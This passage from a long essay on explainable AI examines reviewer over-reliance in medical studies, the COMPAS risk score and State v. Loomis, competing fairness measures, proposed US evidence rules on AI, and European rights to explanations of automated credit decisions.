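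If a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects and o is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if

c / o > a / (1 − a)

To improve the results of a model that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. So a reviewer who improved an old model's results can make a better model's results worse. These thresholds apply when there are only two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". With more, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

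The reviewer in the example agreed with 915 of the model's 1,000 outputs. Someone who approved everything would have agreed with all 1,000 and been right about 900. So people who accept a model's advice more often after seeing explanations aren't necessarily making better decisions. Trust is well placed only if people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is called over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses the term for inappropriately handing a decision to an AI system.

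### Heatmaps and visible weights

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model in three cases and a deliberately biased model in three others. About half of them also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model.

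| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss from biased advice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. The bias was also fairly obvious. According to Michigan Engineering, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

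Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had already found a similar problem with readable models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

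In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed an opaque model with eight features. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

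This weakens the case for readable models, because the participants could see the faulty weight. But they were not experts, and they were pricing one apartment at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Similarly, the doctors who recognised the asthma problem were considering a rule, with no patient waiting for a decision. Readable weights may help someone looking for faults in a model more than someone working through a list of cases.

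### What later studies found

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People who had AI support with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the same kind of AI without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI and explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64% of the time, and one with AI but no explanations about 53% of the time.

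The benefit of explanations fell to 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is indistinguishable from zero. Feature scores, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not clearly differ in their effects. Most of the studies used after-the-fact explanations, so the result is little evidence about readable models.

Explanations can help people catch errors even if their average effect is near zero. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products. All the workers saw an AI quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless products, was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9%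 of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for those without. The workers could compare each image with a picture of a faultless product, so a missing component was probably easy to confirm once a heatmap pointed to the right place.

The same researchers asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Those who saw heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes (50.8%, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't), but they did better overall because they accepted more of its correct answers (82.1%, compared with 72.4%).

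The published rates imply that seven of the 50 X-rays showed a lesion, which gives these average results:

| | Lesions found, out of 7 | False alarms, out of 43 | X-rays judged correctly, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.0 | 3.0 | 45.0 |
| Radiologists with AI score | 6.3 | 13.8 | 35.5 |
| Radiologists with AI score and heatmap | 6.3 | 9.8 | 39.5 |

Human review lowered total accuracy in both groups, but reviewers found lesions that the AI had missed. For each extra lesion found, there were about eight extra false alarms without heatmaps and about five with them. A hospital might accept that, since a missed lesion can be a cancer and a false alarm may only mean another scan. But it could also find more lesions by using the AI alone with a more cautious cut-off, and these figures don't show which approach would raise fewer false alarms.

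### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary prose, which seems to help most when the reader can check the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With a written explanation from a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and people's own accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

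These rates imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers did worse than the AI, while people who also saw explanations did better. LSAT questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose questions whose answers people couldn't easily check. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight answers to very hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong.

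| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw only an argument for the answer accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers, and they were the most likely to call the explanation helpful. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning also persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but in their results it barely changed how many wrong answers people accepted. Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks promising, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

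Doctors have also benefited from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Better advice may account for part of the 7.2-point difference, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't. A list of five possible diagnoses, with a reason for each, did not clearly improve scores compared with having no AI.

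Training doctors to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and were free to consult ChatGPT. Physicians given a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than the others. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

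### Why people miss errors

People can over-rely on a model even when they can see all the evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

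A radiologist's ability to look at the scan is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. But the suggestions in that experiment were wrong far more often than a good screening system's would be, and an early run of correct ones may have encouraged trust. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using a real AI system found more cancers than radiologists without one, without giving false alarms to a larger share of healthy women.

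Too much information can also distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this is why participants who saw the model's weights were worse at noticing the odd apartment. In their first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

Another problem is that an explanation may look equally good whether the output is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its explanations look convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

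(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 91%

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. An answer then has a 91% chance of being right if its explanation is convincing and an 82% chance if it is not. The doctor learns little from the explanation, and overruling every answer with an unconvincing one would usually be a mistake. If only 20% of wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the chances would be 98% and 53%, and the doctor would know which answers to check.

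*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of how clinicians respond to explanations, finds that clinicians often rate heatmaps as easy to understand, but that in the more rigorous studies they are often no more accurate with a heatmap than with the prediction alone. Heatmaps may even make people more likely to accept wrong predictions, especially when the explanations are complex.

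Time pressure probably makes over-reliance on AI worse. The ChatGPT trial's registration on MedPath lists busy clinics, tiredness during long shifts and a diffused sense of responsibility among the possible causes. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* adds that people under a heavy mental load may use an algorithm's output as a shortcut. These causes are plausible, but the ChatGPT trial varied only whether the advice contained errors, so it can't show how much time pressure matters.

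### Designs that reduced errors

An obvious remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with 1,000 people, those who saw the model's weights were no longer worse than those who didn't at correcting its large mistakes.

Answering before seeing the AI's analysis worked less well for doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The clinicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis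 and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

One possible reason is that the AI could see the answers of clinicians who went first. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI went first. Repeating the clinician's diagnoses makes the analysis less useful as a second opinion. Even so, among clinicians who answered first, the AI's analysis improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

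Warnings about unusual cases can also help. In their last experiment, with 800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants' estimates were further from the inflated price, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference. A hospital could use a separate program to give similar warnings about patients unlike those in the model's training data.

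Showing uncertainty has had mixed results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, putting deliberate errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its advice on that case. According to the abstract, these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

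This is a useful gain, but the trial can't show which of the two cues produced it. The researchers also planted the errors, which may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes those models would make themselves. The traffic light would stay green if all the models were wrong at once, which is the difficulty Butler and Finelli found with running several versions of a program.

Showing people the AI's probabilities didn't help on the LSAT questions. They scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with language models, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often took extra time and did not reliably help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Links to sources that people could check worked better.

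To benefit from explanations, people may also need to learn whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both explanations and the right answers, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

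This kind of feedback is hard to arrange in many life-critical uses because the outcome may take years to appear or, as with a refused loan, may never appear.

A hospital can still check whether its own reviewers help. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's output and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. It describes a live test in which 20 people used an ultrasound scanner on the same five patients. Their advice on whether to take a biopsy was right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. A hospital that keeps such records could, once it knows the true diagnoses, calculate c and o for its own staff and find the kinds of case in which review does more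 harm than good.

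## Justice: whether a defendant can challenge a score

Defendants can't refuse a sentence the way patients can refuse treatment, so courts owe them a fair hearing. Defendants must know the case against them, be able to test the evidence, and get a decision from someone who gives reasons. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled that Florida had denied a man due process by sentencing him to death partly on information he "had no opportunity to deny or explain". A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the principle to lighter sentences, because nobody is better placed than the defendant to spot a mistake in the file.

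Both cases involved written reports that the defence had not seen. A risk score is harder to challenge, because a defendant can see the number and still not know how to dispute it.

### The COMPAS score and State v. Loomis

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool sold by an American company, Northpointe. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score, from 1 to 10, their risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. A separate part covers needs such as housing or treatment for addiction. Northpointe treats the weights used to calculate the scores as a trade secret.

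Wisconsin's prisons department chose COMPAS in 2012, and judges were soon seeing its scores. Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report written for his sentencing included high scores on all three COMPAS risk scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

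Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret calculation, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that his report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, so he could check those answers and argue that the score was wrong.

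That offers some protection against a false entry, but not much. Loomis could dispute the 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out whether 11 would have changed his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state said the program compared men with men and women with women.

The ruling did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely outside prison. Judges must also justify the sentence with reasons independent of the score. Each report must include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest the scores may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high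 risk. The warning must also state that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. If that was true, the score did not harm Loomis, but it also did not help the judge much. In a closer case, a high score could persuade a judge who then gives only the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime as reasons, and an appeal court could not tell from those reasons that the score had mattered. The chief justice wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but an appeal court would have the same difficulty telling which of the two a judge had done.

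Another justice, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, yet had turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the ruling failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

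### Glenn Rodriguez's disputed answer

Glenn Rodriguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when a New York parole board turned him down in 2016. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, writing in 2017, attributed the decision to a high COMPAS score. Rodriguez found that one of the answers used to produce the score, about his conduct in prison, was wrong. Since he didn't know how much that answer counted, he couldn't show how the mistake had affected his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. He returned to the board in 2017 with the same score, argued for release despite it, and was granted parole.

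Secrecy caused the harm here. If COMPAS was a simple sum, Rodriguez needed only the weight on one answer. If it was complicated, the weights might have meant nothing to him, but someone could still have changed the answer and rerun the program in minutes. Rerunning works on any model, however opaque, so a person who wants to know whether an error affected their score needs only a right to have it recalculated.

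Loomis wanted to question whether the calculation was sound and whom it compared him with. A psychologist who testified for him said the judge didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Answering these questions would have required disclosure about the data and the tests as well as the weights.

### Two measures of fairness

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It had obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest within two years. Its counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

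| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a score of 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a score below 5 | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a score of 5 or more, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a risk.

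Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, replied that this is not how researchers test for bias. They found that a given score means roughly the same thing for white and black defendants. Among people rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% at medium risk and 73% and 75% at high risk. They attributed the difference in overall rearrest rates to the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, not to the score.

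They also objected that ProPublica had tested the score on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county. London would allow a model only for tasks it has passed tests for, and by that standard the county should not have been using the score this way.

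ProPublica had also fitted a regression to the scores, in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, ages and later arrests. Rudin points out that this regression was an after-the-fact explanation of a black box. COMPAS might not use race at all. If it treats age or past offences in a way that a simple regression can't reproduce, race may appear to matter because it is correlated with both. Anyone with the formula could have checked directly whether it used race.

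Publishing the formula would not have settled the rest of the argument, because both sides had their figures right. Suppose a score rates people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 40 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Share of high ratings that were right | 67% | 67% |
| Share of rearrested people rated high | 67% | 67% |
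| Share of people not rearrested who were rated high | 50% (20 of 40) | 14% (10 of 70) |

A high rating indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups, and the score identifies the same share of those who are rearrested. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than three times as likely as those in group B to get a high rating. To match group A's rate of 50%, the score would have to rate 35 of the 70 people in group B who are not rearrested as high risk. Only 20 of the 55 high ratings in group B would then be correct, or 36%, and a judge would have to interpret the same rating differently for each group.

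The general relation is

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

where p is the share of the group who are rearrested, v is the share of high ratings that are right, and t is the share of rearrested people who get a high rating. If p differs between two groups, then v, t and the false alarm rate can't all be equal, unless the score never raises a false alarm or never catches anyone. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result in the same year.

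The trade-off between predictive value and the false alarm rate applies to a judge's hunches and a printed scorecard as much as to COMPAS. A judge reading a score has good reason to care about its predictive value, and a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false alarm rate. Choosing between the two measures is a political decision, and a court can't avoid it by buying a more readable model.

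### As good as COMPAS with two features

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, used ProPublica's data to test whether COMPAS, a secret model, predicted reoffending better than simpler methods. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of the defendants. A logistic regression that used only age and number of earlier convictions was correct for 66.8%, and one with five more features was correct for 66.6%. Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants to people recruited online, in groups of 20. The groups' majority verdicts were correct 67% of the time.

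None of these results is very good, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right for the roughly 55% of defendants who were not rearrested. But the results show that the secrecy gave the courts no extra accuracy. Abrahamson had already cited a similar result in 2016, from a study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted as well as COMPAS did.

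Northpointe, by then called Equivant, replied that most of the 137 questions in COMPAS concern people's needs, and that the risk score has only six inputs. If so, for most of the questions, a typing error in the answer would not change the risk score. COMPAS would also never have been very complicated, and Loomis's lawyers could probably have understood the formula if the company had handed it over.

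### What a published scorecard leaves open

Some risk scores use published rules. In 2017 New Jersey adopted one of these, the Public Safety Assessment, for decisions about release before trial. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record. For the risk of a new arrest, another charge that was already pending adds 3 points, an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds 1 and an earlier sentence of imprisonment adds 2. A 30-year-old with all three has 6 points, which converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If the court had already dismissed the pending charge, the correct total is 3 points, which converts to a score of 3. A defence lawyer can work this out by hand and show the judge the dismissal.

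Public points would have given Rodriguez the information he lacked. They also let people object to a rule itself. The same card adds 2 points for anyone aged 22 or younger, and a lawyer can argue that a court shouldn't hold a client's age against them. With COMPAS, defendants can only guess at the rules. ProPublica described a young woman with four juvenile misdemeanours who scored 8 after taking a child's bike and scooter, while a man with two earlier armed robberies scored 3 after a petty theft. He later committed grand theft, and she was not arrested again. One such pair is little evidence of accuracy in general, but she could reasonably have asked which answers produced her score.

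Even a public scorecard predicts a person's behaviour from that of a group. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early and has done badly under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even with no violent offence on record. Such a person can't contest the score as they could an error in their arrest record, because the score may be accurate for people like them. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, so a defendant can argue that theirs is one of them, but the score doesn't show which cases those are.

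Judges also generalise from past cases, and they don't disclose how much weight they give each factor. Flores and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical scores predicted reoffending better than professional judgement alone. That is a good argument for using some score where a court has to predict reoffending, but it doesn't justify a secret one, because two public features predict it just as well.

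A more serious problem is that these models learn from arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 100 people return from prison to each of two districts, and 40 in each commit an offence within two years. Police catch half of the offenders in the first district but only a quarter in the second, so the records show 20 rearrests in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those records will learn that whatever distinguishes people in the first district doubles their risk. Testing won't expose the mistake, because the test uses the same kind of records. Reading the card may not either, since "number of earlier arrests" looks like a sensible feature. To find the mistake, someone would need evidence about offending that doesn't come from the police, such as surveys of victims.

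The cut-off is a separate choice. At ProPublica's cut-off of 5, COMPAS flagged 3,317 of 7,214 defendants. Of those flagged, 1,282 were not rearrested, while 1,216 of those not flagged were. Raising the cut-off to 8 widened the racial gap. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged. A county can't determine from the data how many people it should be willing to hold needlessly to prevent one new offence. A legislature can set that number in public, and defendants are entitled to know it, but a defendant who scores one point above the resulting cut-off has no error to challenge.

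### Rules for evidence from AI

American federal courts have been drafting a rule for AI evidence that a party presents without an expert witness, such as a facial recognition match introduced by someone who ran the search but doesn't know how the system works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft of this rule, Rule 707. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case, which is the same standard that applies to human experts. The party would normally need an expert to show this.

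The draft's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and produce validation studies with a low error rate. Allowing good tests to outweigh opacity is close to London's position, except that the draft puts the burden on whoever wants to use the model.

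The note also tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether the other side has learned enough about how and why the system works. All of these questions would have been hard to answer satisfactorily for COMPAS as it stood in the Loomis case.

Even so, Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis. It covers evidence at trial, and the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, which is why the Wisconsin justices declined to consider whether COMPAS was scientific enough to be admissible. Parole boards don't follow those rules either. Defendants would get strong protection against AI used to help prove guilt, but much less against AI used to help decide how long they spend in prison.

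The rule may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee chose to consult experts before going further, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October on whether a rule is needed. Some commenters on an earlier draft saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union said that prosecutors were already using such evidence without experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version at least three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

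Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*), and a British judge has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). These measures deal with what parties and their witnesses bring to court, but judges' offices have also begun to use language models. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) covers a panel of three American judges who discussed how they use these models and which duties a judge should never delegate. In November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) set up a permanent committee to recommend safeguards.

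A language model could leave a defendant worse off than Loomis was. If a clerk asks the model to summarise the file and it leaves out a letter from an employer, the judge may never learn of the letter, and the defendant has no list of 21 answers to check for the mistake. A fairly simple remedy is for the court to give the summary to both sides before the hearing, as it would with any other report.

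### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Courts may also explain AI to win people's trust. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the results on a seven-point scale. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the AI and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation.

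The researchers think explanations make people feel respected, and so see the process as fairer. Respect is worth having, and an appeal costs money and brings months of worry, so persuading someone to drop a hopeless one helps them. But courts also find their mistakes through appeals. The press release doesn't mention any test of whether people could tell a sound ruling from a faulty one. A general explanation of how the AI works can't help them do that, yet it reduced their wish to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did.

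Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 10 of them wrong, and people appeal half of the right rulings and half of the wrong ones. That produces 45 hopeless appeals and 5 good ones. If an explanation persuades a fifth of each group of appellants to give up, the court hears 9 fewer hopeless appeals, but one more person lives with a wrong ruling. A useful explanation would reduce the number of hopeless appeals and maintain or increase the number of good ones, because people with a wrong entry in their file would find it. The participants were only imagining a case, and real defendants facing prison may be harder to placate. A court should judge its explanations by how many of its wrong rulings people still appeal rather than by how satisfied people feel.

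## Finance: whether reasons for a refusal can be used

Nobody has a general right to a loan, but people who are refused one can lose a home or a business, so laws in Europe and the United States entitle them to reasons. They want reasons either to get a better result next time or to show that the lender should reverse its decision now, and a reason that helps with one can be useless for the other.

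### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading European case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The phone company relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

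Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The score made it even harder to see why she had failed a credit check for a payment of €10 a month.

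An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said she needed at least the data the company had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she would also need a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, to check that the company was telling the truth.

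The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what EU law required. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU ruled that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its calculation is too complicated to explain.

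The CJEU also said that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by rerunning its model, so the ruling doesn't force lenders to use readable models. The words "actually applied" do seem to exclude an unfaithful explanation, however plausible, although the court didn't discuss particular methods.

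A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow this. Eric Loomis would have benefited from this kind of review, because the Wisconsin judges ruled on COMPAS without learning how it worked. But the procedure is slow, and CK's case went back to the court in Vienna more than five years after she first won.

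### Which European decisions need an explanation

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. The GDPR generally forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

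These rules can also apply to a credit bureau that only calculates a score and leaves the decision to the lender. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract, according to the legal news site Mondaq. This prevents a bureau and a lender from each saying that the other owes the explanation. But an applicant may find it hard to prove how strongly a lender relied on a score.

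The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold for requiring an explanation. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the credit assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Under Article 18(8), the lender must then explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Applicants can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive doesn't define "logic", which Górski notes could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas.

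Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring, and entitles people to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so Article 86 is unlikely to help many people before then. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for consumer loans, which would leave it mainly for decisions outside lending.

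### Reasons and supervision in the United States

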